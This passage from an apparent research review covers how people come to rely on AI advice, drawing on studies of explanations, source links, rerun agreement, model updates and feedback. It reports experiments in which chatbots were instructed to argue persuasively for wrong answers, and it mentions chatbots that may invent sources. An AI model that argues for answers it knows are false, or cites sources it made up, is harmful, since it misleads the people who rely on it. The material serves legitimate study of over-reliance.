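Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source link in any of the four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. The links in these tasks were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but a chatbot that invents its sources could make people more confident in wrong answers, since several participants said that merely seeing links made an answer more credible.

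Explanations may also discourage people from checking. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71.4% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after a bare answer, compared with 28.2% after an answer with an explanation. But a developer who removes explanations to make a chatbot less persuasive also removes the text in which a reader might have spotted a contradiction or other mistake.

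In the think-aloud sessions, nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's text to be at least partly an account of how it had arrived at its answer. Even a contradiction doesn't show whether such an account is faithful. In the Brazil example, the model may never have used the population figures to produce its "yes", or it may have used them and got the arithmetic wrong.

### Several answers side by side

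A chatbot user can ask the same question twice and compare the responses. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, collected 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses by repeating questions, rewording them or asking whether the first answer was correct. In some pairs, the main answers differed. In others, the answer stayed the same but the supporting details changed, or one response gave more of them. Most often, only the wording differed, so many of the differences a user sees between reruns are harmless.

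Lee and colleagues then asked 252 people to read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany, with supporting details edited to match. Participants answered three questions about the material and rated the AI's ability. When the passages gave different answers, people rated the AI as less capable but understood the material better. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three.

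This result is not evidence that disagreement improves reliance. Comprehension questions test whether people took in the text, and a person can remember that one passage named Germany and the other the United Kingdom without knowing which to believe. The experiment also used a single question and divided participants among 14 arrangements of right and wrong passages, with about 18 people in each.

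Lee and colleagues also estimated how the effects would vary with the AI's accuracy. Among people who read two passages, confidence in the AI's ability fell less and comprehension rose more when the AI was more accurate. Reading three passages lowered both confidence and comprehension. Disagreements also become rarer as accuracy rises. If each response has a 60% chance of being right, errors are independent and there is only one possible wrong answer, two responses will disagree 48% of the time. At 90%, they will disagree 18% of the time.

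In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, each considered one question with the help of a single GPT-4 response, then ten responses at once, then ten with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. Half of them saw the sets of ten first. Their questionnaire answers about trust, mental effort and how human the AI seemed did not differ statistically significantly between these conditions, but with only 19 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

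The interviews show that people can interpret the same pattern in opposite ways. One participant said that ten similar responses made the model seem reliable. Another said that disagreement would lower their trust, but also took the variety of facts in the responses as a sign that the model was knowledgeable.

One logic puzzle in the study was to work out which of three unrelated people has an elder brother. Olive has a sister, while Keira and Clarissa each have a brother. Keira was the first child born in her family, and the other two were the last in theirs. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten responses in one set began by naming Keira, so a reader who went with the majority would have been wrong. However, five of those eight went on to say that Keira's brother must be younger than she is. In this case, contradictions within the responses were a much better warning than disagreement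 between them.

Agreement between reruns is good evidence that an answer is right only if the model's errors are fairly random. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, wrongly denied that an Argentinian salt flat is south of an Indian river in 126 of 200 responses. If someone asked it twice, both responses would be wrong about 40% of the time and both right at most 14%, so when the two agreed, they would be wrong in about three cases out of four. Some of the people Kim and colleagues observed became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer, which would have been a mistake with this question.

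### Explanations before and after an update

In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) tested how people respond when a model update changes the explanations they see. Participants recruited online made a series of decisions with advice from an AI model, which the researchers updated halfway through. Everyone saw the same explanations in the first half. In the second half, some participants saw explanations similar to the old ones, and others saw very different ones. Every group received the same recommendations, so any difference between groups had to come from the explanations.

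It wasn't obvious beforehand whether a change in a model's explanations after an update would lower or raise people's trust in it. People might trust the model less because it no longer matched their understanding of it. But they might also expect updates to bring improvements, and take a big change in the explanations as a sign of a big improvement.

Wang and Yin ran the experiment first with mushrooms, which participants classified as poisonous or safe, and then with loans, where they predicted whether a borrower would default. Most people know little about mushrooms but have some idea of what makes a borrower risky, and the researchers used a pilot study to find out what those ideas were. In one version of the loan experiment, bigger changes to the explanations brought them closer to common sense, and in the other, bigger changes moved them further from it.

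Participants noticed the changes in the explanations in both settings, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often people followed the advice. In the loan experiments, people's reported trust and satisfaction did change, depending on whether the new explanations fitted what they already believed. Part of this effect came from how accurate people thought the model was, although the researchers had kept its recommendations the same.

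If a bank's officers respond in this way, they will trust the system less when an update replaces a sensible-looking reason with a strange one, even if the strange reason is the faithful one, and they would be pleased by an update that replaces a true but odd explanation with a false but familiar one. So people may care less about whether an explanation has changed than about whether they like the new one. The experiments probably made changes easier to notice than in ordinary use, since Wang and Yin used simplified explanations and updates that produced obvious differences. A failure to find an effect on behaviour also doesn't prove there is none.

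### Small changes to a case

The closest test of stability is *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. They invited 30 people through their social networks to work with a model that predicted secondary-school pupils' grades from ten facts, such as study time, absences and past failures. Participants saw a pupil's record, the model's prediction and a LIME explanation. They then predicted a grade after two successive small changes to the record, each with a new explanation. The researchers edited the LIME scores by hand so that they changed slightly in some tasks and drastically in others.

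Participants rated five statements about trust, such as "The ML explanation system is trustworthy", and their ratings did not differ significantly between stable and unstable explanations. But what Wang and colleagues call behaviour-based trust was significantly higher with stable explanations (*t* = 3.842, *p* < 0.001).

The behavioural result is better evidence that stable explanations helped people make good predictions than that people relied on them more without saying so. The study measured the share of participants' decisions that were appropriate, which is much closer to accuracy than to trust or reliance. Participants would score well if they ignored a confusing explanation and worked out the right grade alone, and badly if they trusted the explanation completely and followed it to a wrong grade. Stable explanations may have helped because whatever participants had learned from the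 first explanation still applied after the record changed.

Even that is uncertain, because the explanations differed in more than stability. The researchers built the stable explanations from ones they had adjusted to match how important each feature was to the model. Changing the scores drastically would usually have made the explanations less faithful as well as less stable.

Participants in the same study also worked with explanations that matched the model's feature importance, with explanations that the researchers had altered so that they did not match it, and with no explanation. They made appropriate decisions more often with either kind of explanation than with none, but no more often with faithful explanations than with altered ones. Their questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly either. If faithfulness made no difference here, it may not explain the advantage of stable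 explanations. But 30 people are too few to rule out a difference, and the researchers judged faithfulness against a single ranking of features for the whole model, which may not be right for every pupil.

People did better when explanations were stable, but they showed no sign of benefiting when explanations were true. Taken at face value, this is worrying, because a tool that gave stable but false reasons might do well in a user test.

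### Visible and invisible inconsistency

In all these experiments, the researchers showed the conflicting statements or explanations to the same person, who could therefore notice the inconsistency and react to it. The contradictions about Brazil were a few lines apart, the passages about Nobel laureates were part of one task, and the changing explanations of a pupil's grade came one after another.

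Nadia and Tom each see only one letter, so neither can react to the difference between the two. We therefore can't infer from the experiments with Theta that unstable explanations make people more cautious. If each explanation looks sensible on its own, an unstable tool should persuade people who see only one case as well as a stable tool would.

In the experiments, people accepted Theta's wrong answers more often when it gave an explanation. Seeing two explanations contradict each other could undo this effect, but not when the explanations go to different people, because nobody reads both. An unstable explanation could then persuade people to accept a wrong answer without their seeing a contradiction that would warn them.

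Even an experienced loan officer could miss that similar applicants get different reasons, because she would have to see both files, and such close matches are rare. If she reads 40 letters a week, there are 780 possible pairs among them. If one pair in 10,000 is as similar as Nadia and Tom, she would see such a pair within the same week about once every 13 weeks. She would also have to remember the first letter when she read the second, and check that the files matched. In the experiment on updates, by contrast, everyone saw a series of explanations designed to make the change obvious.

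A chatbot user can create a near-twin by changing a detail and asking again, but few may bother. Most of the participants who could check Theta's answer by clicking a link never did so, although clicking takes less effort than rewriting a question and comparing two long responses. Even contradictions within one response can go unnoticed. To spot the one about Brazil, a reader had to compare the two population figures with the claim about two-thirds, and many apparently didn't. Kim and colleagues point out that their explanations were short and needed no special knowledge, and that a contradiction might have little or no effect in a long technical text.

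People who see many cases together, such as developers and auditors, are best placed to notice unstable explanations. The auditors who objected when a corrected typo changed the reason for a risk flag had seen the explanation before and after the correction. An applicant who saw only the final version could not have noticed the change. Public distrust is therefore unlikely to push companies towards stable explanations unless someone collects and compares them.

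### When inconsistency is a useful warning

Whether people should be wary of a contradictory answer depends on how often such answers are wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a contradiction lowers agreement by *d* percentage points whether the chatbot is right or wrong. If a share *q* of its contradictory answers are right, people's accuracy on those answers changes by

$$d\,(1-2q)$$

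In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, *d* was about 22.8 points and half of the contradictory answers were right by design (*q* = 0.5), so the formula gives zero, in line with what they found. By the same formula, people would gain about 22.8 points if all the contradictory answers were wrong, and lose about 18 if 90% were right.

A good chatbot is right most of the time, so even its contradictory answers may mostly be right. The table applies the formula to a chatbot that gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, assuming 25 of the wrong ones contain a contradiction.

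| Right answers that contain a contradiction | Share of contradictory answers that are right | Change in accuracy on contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 900 | 0% | +22.8 points |
| 18 of 900 (2%) | 42% | +3.7 points |
| 45 of 900 (5%) | 64% | −6.5 points |
| 225 of 900 (25%) | 90% | −18.2 points |

In the third row, contradictions are five times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, yet people would still do worse by becoming more sceptical. If a chatbot is 90% accurate, contradictions would have to be at least nine times as common in wrong answers for this kind of general caution to help.

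The experiments do not establish how often contradictions occur in explanations for wrong answers relative to right ones. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of 12 explanations for wrong answers and none of 12 for right ones. If contradictions were unrelated to correctness, all three would still have appeared among the wrong answers about 11% of the time. The researchers also supplied the answers and had ChatGPT write explanations to justify them. A model told to justify a wrong answer may contradict itself more often than one that reaches a wrong answer on its own.

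The calculation assumes that people respond to a contradiction by switching to the other answer. Checking the answer is usually better, because it can catch wrong answers without rejecting right ones. If a chatbot's memo on Tom gives his income as $50,000 in one paragraph and $15,000 in another, the loan officer can look up his income instead of deciding whether to trust the chatbot. Kim and colleagues propose software that detects contradictions and highlights them for readers, which seems most promising when readers also have a source to check against.

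Inconsistency between feature attributions calls for a different response. When a second run of SHAP gives Alice three new factors, the model's decision has not changed, because SHAP plays no part in making it. The new factors are a good reason to doubt the list and run the software for longer, but not to think the refusal was a mistake. A loan officer who overruled refusals whenever SHAP's factors varied would let the software's random numbers influence who gets a loan.

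Instability that remains after many runs may be more informative, since it can show that the model responds differently to two similar files. The research on uncertainty found SHAP more stable in cases with less randomness in the data, which gives some support for treating lasting instability as a sign of a difficult case. But unstable explanations can also be accurate, as with the gradients of the max function, or a bank's model that really refuses Nadia for her balance and Tom for the length of his loan. An officer who took the instability as a sign of error would reject a true explanation, and perhaps a sound decision too.

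## How do people learn when to rely on a system?

People learn when to rely on a system mainly by finding out where it was right and wrong. A loan officer who starts work with a new model does not know which of its refusals to doubt. After some months she may notice that it misjudges self-employed applicants and begin to overrule it on their files. Researchers call her understanding of where the system succeeds and fails a mental model.

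One simple way to describe the learning is to treat her first impression as if it were a handful of cases she had already seen, *a* of them right and *b* wrong. After she sees *s* more correct outputs and *f* more errors, her estimate of the system's accuracy is

$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+s+f}$$

If she starts with no real opinion (*a* = *b* = 1), her estimate is 50%. Four correct outputs raise it to 83%, and four errors lower it to 17%. If she starts with a high opinion of AI (*a* = 9, *b* = 1), her estimate is 90%. Four correct outputs raise it only to 93%, and four errors still leave it at 64%.

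She can use a single estimate to decide how often to follow the model, but not which advice to reject. She needs a separate estimate for each kind of case to decide that, and forming those takes far more experience. If one applicant in 20 is self-employed and she handles 40 files a week, she sees about two self-employed applicants a week.

The loan officer also has to learn the correct answers, preferably while she still remembers the model's advice. The model's errors have to be related to something she can see in the file, and it has to keep making them on the same kinds of cases. Lending provides little feedback on whether the model was right, because a borrower may take years to default and a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The officer can discover a wrong refusal only by overruling the model and making the loan, so she learns less about its refusals the more often she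 follows them.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, built an online game to study how people learn when to rely on an AI. Paid players decided whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so players couldn't get better at the task itself, only at knowing when Marvin was wrong. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a "compute" button, which always found the right answer but earned nothing.

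Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted everything would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average. To make money, players had to learn Marvin's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. For example, Marvin might fail on every blue square. A player who worked this out could compute the blue squares, accept the rest and earn 3.2 cents per object on average.

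In the game, Bansal and colleagues varied how many features the boundary involved and how random the errors were. They report that players learned a boundary more easily when it had fewer features and no randomness, and that a good mental model could greatly improve results.

Random errors also make knowing the boundary less useful. Suppose Marvin failed on only half of the blue squares, and blue squares made up 40% of the objects, so it was still right on 80% of all objects. Players would do best to compute every blue square, including those Marvin had labelled correctly, and could earn at most 2.4 cents per object.

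This is the closest evidence that predictable behaviour helps people calibrate their reliance. But it concerns predictable errors, not consistent explanations, since Marvin gave only a label. A system could explain similar cases alike and still make errors that nobody could predict. The game also made learning unusually easy, because players saw the result of each decision immediately and the objects had few visible features. A loan model's errors may depend on dozens of entries in an applicant's file, or on facts missing from it.

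### Updates that move the errors

An update to a system can make a user's mental model of it wrong. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned that a system with 95% overall accuracy can be trusted on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate one that makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and accepts the new errors.

They tested the problem by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% after 75 of the game's 150 objects. For some players, the updated Marvin failed only within the old boundary. If it had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. The first kind of update improved players' results, but the second left them worse off than no update would have.

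The pay-offs show why. A player who keeps computing blue squares and accepting everything else still earns 3.2 cents per object after the first kind of update, because she never accepts an error. After the second kind, if all the new errors fall outside the blue squares, she earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object until she learns the new boundary.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

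$$C=\frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

To test ordinary training, researchers trained one model on 200 examples and a successor on 5,000. They scored the successor by the share of the old model's correct predictions that it also got right. A simple model for predicting which borrowers would fail to repay scored 0.66. The new version ranked borrowers by risk better than the old one, but it was wrong on 34% of the cases the old one had got right. The lowest score was 0.40, for predicting deaths in hospital. This suggests that better ranking did not always mean more correct predictions, because if the old model had been right about 80% of patients, the new one would have been wrong about at least 48%.

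Developers can reduce new errors by penalising them during training:

$$L_c = L(h_2)+\lambda\cdot\mathbf{1}[h_1\text{ is right}]\cdot L(h_2)$$

Here *L*(*h*<sub>2</sub>) is the new model's usual penalty for a poor prediction on a case, and *h*<sub>1</sub> is the old model. Cases that the old model got right therefore count 1 + *λ* times as much as the others. On all three datasets, the researchers could improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but high compatibility reduced performance more.

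Wang and Yin found no reliable effect on reliance when an update changed only the explanations. In the game with Marvin, the recommendations changed, and players lost money. A bank that updates its model should therefore tell its officers which kinds of files the model now gets wrong, even if the explanations look the same.

### Conversations with and without feedback

Chatbots can argue for a wrong answer, which might make their errors harder to learn from than Marvin's. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again. In the first three experiments the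 adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was correct.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A "helpful" adviser argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" one half the time and an "unhelpful" one never. In the fifth conversation, every adviser argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in that conversation. Participants with feedback were told the correct answer after each earlier question.

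| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

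When people got feedback, they followed an adviser with a good record more than one with a bad record, but without feedback the record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that people preferred the unhelpful model.

The first two experiments ended with a question that participants were very unsure about, which made them easy to persuade. The third ended with the question they were most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch to its answer was a mistake. Going by the raw rates, feedback made people less likely to switch when the model had always been wrong before (21% against 48% without feedback) but more likely to switch when it had always been right (67% against 38%).

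Those people may still have behaved sensibly. Someone who has just watched an adviser get four hard questions right has good reason to defer to it on the fifth. In Fok and Weld's terms, the people in the study over-relied when judged by outcome, but perhaps not when judged by strategy. They had learned from feedback how often the adviser was right, but not how to recognise a wrong answer.

Participants without feedback still had some evidence to go on. The early conversations in the second experiment covered questions they felt sure about. When they disagreed with the model in those conversations, they sided with the unhelpful model 53% of the time and the helpful one 83% of the time. Afterwards, they estimated that the helpful model had been wrong less often. Yet by the last question they followed both models equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to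 keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

Knowing the subject only partly protects people from being persuaded by false answers. When Jones and colleagues combined the experiments, the chatbots were about as persuasive for false answers as for true ones among people who were 50% confident. Among people who were 90% confident, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. But people usually consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of, and 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

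Even people who judged the adviser correctly did not always act on that judgment. In the first experiment, those with the unhelpful model rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but followed it 61% of the time. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, rating honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to mislead them. The cause matters because a chatbot that is weak at physics may still be good at logic, while one that is trying to mislead could do so on any subject.

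### Hints and human advisers

The hints in the third experiment named an answer and attributed it to an AI, but gave no reasons. They persuaded people 17% of the time overall, compared with 42% for conversations. A good record made hints more persuasive too, and on the researchers' main measure this effect was not significantly smaller than for conversations. People may therefore use an adviser's record as a simple cue, even when they haven't built up trust in the adviser through conversation.

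In the fourth experiment, some participants received advice from other participants instead of GPT-5. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. GPT-5 was much more persuasive with a helpful record than with a mixed one, but the record made no significant difference for human advisers.

This study can't cleanly test whether people prefer AI advice to human advice, because the human advisers had no special knowledge and often had to argue for an answer they didn't believe. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for GPT-5. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations. A knowledgeable colleague might gain far more from a good record than these advisers did.

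Reliance on GPT-5 was also high from the start. When it disagreed with participants on the first question, they switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. A helpful record raised the rate for GPT-5 only to 90%, not a significant increase. This fits the example of the loan officer whose opinion of AI starts high and has little room to rise. However, GPT-5 was given the true answer more often on the first questions than on the last ones. In a later comparison that allowed for this, a helpful record raised the rate from 74% to 90%.

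Most of this evidence comes from young people doing an unusual task. After exclusions, the first three experiments had 671 participants, all undergraduates at one US university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth had 386 US adults from an online panel, but all of those who received advice also got feedback, so the finding that people don't adjust without feedback comes only from students. Participants weren't paid for correct answers, and they had all five conversations in one sitting. A chatbot assigned to argue for falsehoods may be more or less persuasive than one that makes unintentional errors. Feedback in everyday use is also usually less clear than a message giving the correct answer, but more available than in the other groups, which got none.

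### Errors on easy and hard tasks

People might learn more from some errors than from others. If a system fails at something simple, users may conclude that it can't do anything harder, as they would with a person. This conclusion can be wrong because AI systems often fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 US adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best to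 bid what the chance is worth to them.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a questionnaire, people lowered their expectations of AI more after errors on easy diagrams (*p* = 0.036), but that result is significant only in a one-sided test.

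Participants seem to have responded only weakly to the number of errors. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had seen, and who cared only about her average winnings, would bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so many may also have doubted their own skill.

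Average bids also can't show whether people learned where the tool failed. Someone who had learned that it failed on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, so her average might not change. Anthis and colleagues suggest that what matters may be how clearly users can see the pattern of errors, whether or not they expected that pattern. That would fit the results from Marvin's game, where blue squares were an arbitrary place to fail. Anthis and colleagues propose testing this by making the errors random or harder to spot.

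### Checking in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, users get little of the feedback that these experiments provided unless they look for it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how often they do. They collected 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from two public collections of conversations, and used a language model to sort the messages. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these cases.

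They may not have relied on all of the other 71.3%, because Biswas and Lin count a user as accepting an answer if she carries on without visibly questioning it. She may have looked it up elsewhere, or ignored it and asked about something else. The records also don't include what she believed beforehand, what she did in the end or whether the answer was right, so nobody can calculate from them how often people over-relied. A challenge doesn't prove good judgement either, since the user may have been wrong.

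The 28.7% figure is approximate. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels, but the researchers did not measure how many checks and challenges the language model missed. One of the collections consists of conversations that people chose to share publicly, which may not be typical.

The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% appeared to invoke research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% figure is probably too high, because only about two-thirds of a small sample of these apparent references were genuine. Some sources that users saw on screen may also be missing from the records.

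If people became more sceptical after catching an error, one challenge should make another more likely. Users challenged 34.6% of answers right after a previous challenge and 10.1% after accepting one, but most of this gap of about 25 points exists because some conversations contain many more challenges than others. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of exchanges within each conversation, about 18 points of the gap remained, so at most about 6 points could reflect what had just happened. Like the students who resisted a false answer and then followed the next one, users may not treat a doubtful answer as evidence about the chatbot in general.

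### Feeling able to predict a system

People can also wrongly believe that they have learned how a system behaves. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire that measures how predictable a system seems to its users. Users rate six statements from 1 to 7, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior", and their ratings are averaged.

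In one study, 200 people used a system that classified the sentiment of texts. The researchers varied how random the system was and whether it explained its outputs, and compared how predictable people rated it with how well they could predict what it would do. Explanations changed how predictable the system seemed but not how accurately people predicted it. More randomness made their predictions worse without making the system seem less predictable.

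People who felt better able to predict the system tended to predict it more accurately, so the ratings were of some use, but people who trusted the system more tended to predict it less accurately. The finding on explanations differs from that of Hong and Roth, whose participants predicted GPT-4's answers better with its explanations. Whether explanations improve prediction probably depends on the system and the kind of explanation, so a developer can't assume that users who feel more confident have learned anything.

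The finding on randomness is especially concerning for erratic systems, since users may not realise how little they can predict. A bank could test this by asking its officers to predict the model's verdicts on 20 new files and comparing their scores with their confidence. It would also need to ask which verdicts they expected to be wrong, because predicting a system's outputs, which Schuff and colleagues tested, is different from predicting its errors, which Marvin's players had to do.

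## Do explanations and other aids reduce over-reliance?

Explanations usually make people more willing to follow an AI system, whether it is right or wrong. Some other aids may reduce over-reliance, but they can also make people reject good advice.

Explanations are supposed to help people spot wrong answers. For example, a loan officer might see that a missed payment cited against Tom belongs to another customer. This will happen often only if people read the explanations, find something in them they can check, and the system gives worse reasons for wrong answers than for right ones.

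### When the AI is no better than its users

By 2020, many experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people it advised, and would have made better decisions alone than they made with its help. The table shows four of the paper's examples.

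| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (another study) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In this situation accuracy can rise even if people learn nothing from the explanations. Suppose people alone have accuracy *H*, the AI has accuracy *A*, and people switch to the AI's answer in a random share *s* of their disagreements. Their accuracy will then average

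$$H+s(A-H)$$

In the first row, switching at random in 65.5% of disagreements gives 51.1 + 0.655 × 35.9, or 74.6%, the accuracy participants achieved. An explanation that only persuaded people to switch more often would therefore have made them more accurate. But if the person and the AI are equally accurate, *A* − *H* is zero, so switching at random gains nothing and people can improve only by telling good advice from bad.

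Bansal and colleagues ran this harder test with 1,626 people and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a US law school admission test. They picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or argued for an answer to a test question.

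Bansal and colleagues found that people working with the AI did better in every condition than either people or the AI alone, but explanations gave no significant benefit over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A pilot study with 150 people suggests that explanations can mislead when a beer review opens with praise and ends with criticism, because participants may stop at the highlighted opening and miss the ending.

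This experiment can't show whether explanations are better than the AI's answer alone, because the comparison group also saw the AI's confidence. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* made that comparison with 274 people, who identified birds in 12 photographs with help from an AI that was right on seven. The table includes how often they corrected a wrong first answer after right advice (RAIR) and how often they kept a right first answer despite wrong advice (RSR).

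| What came with the AI's answer | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlighted parts of the photograph | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Similar photographs with highlights | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Without explanations, people corrected 41% of their wrong answers after right advice and abandoned 11% of their right answers after wrong advice, a gap of 30 percentage points. With explanations, the gap was between 17 and 28 points. Results varied widely between participants, so this doesn't prove that explanations made people worse at judging advice, but the researchers found no sign that they helped.

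### Results from hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved performance when people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better.

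The same researchers later repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the results of 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody caught.

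In the 2026 analysis, AI systems that gave explanations improved people's performance more than those that did not (*p* = 0.002). The formula above shows how this could be true even though it seems to conflict with the experiment on beer reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues compared people using AI with people working alone, and found larger gains when the AI outperformed the people. In those cases, an explanation that persuades people to follow the AI whether or not it is right will help. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways, and the researchers treat the finding about explanations as exploratory.

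### Why explanations often fail

One account is that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, so they accept its answer without weighing the reasons. If so, an explanation should make people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers, and its content should hardly matter.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. Some also saw an explanation, which presented the same information as highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or text. People with no experience of AI who saw the text switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3% of the time) as when it was right (76.7%).

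Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanations in 44.8% of cases, so many can't have read them closely. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87% of those who saw that explanation did not comply. The researchers now consider this test badly designed because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Some participants may also have read the instruction but declined to give an answer they knew was wrong.

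The bird experiment counts against the idea that merely showing an explanation is enough to make people accept advice. People who saw highlighted photographs accepted correct advice less often than those who saw no explanation (33% versus 41%), though the difference may be due to chance.

A second account is based on effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the cost of thinking about a case against the benefit. As a simple version, suppose an answer is wrong with probability *p*, catching the error is worth *L* to the person, and checking costs *c*. Then she should check if

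$$p\,L>c$$

If a loan officer thinks the model is wrong on 10% of files and would value catching a mistake at $20, checking a file is worth up to $2 of her time. An explanation that takes as long to work through as the file doesn't make checking faster, so it should not change how often she checks. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit for this reason. If they are right, over-reliance should fall when explanations are easier to use or the stakes are higher. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* reports that five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues supported both predictions.

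The dropout study partly fits this account. People took only about half as long over their second choice when the AI agreed with their first, as one would expect if they saw little to gain from checking. But slower choices were less accurate. People were right 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds over the final choice, and 66.8% when they took more than 20. Harder cases probably took longer, so this doesn't mean that thinking did harm, but it doesn't support the idea that more reading is enough.

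Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes this easy. Suppose a bar chart shows that Nadia's balance counted heavily against her. The loan officer can confirm the balance, but can't tell from the chart whether someone with that balance will default. By contrast, the officer can catch a memo that misquotes Nadia's income, because the right figure is in her file.

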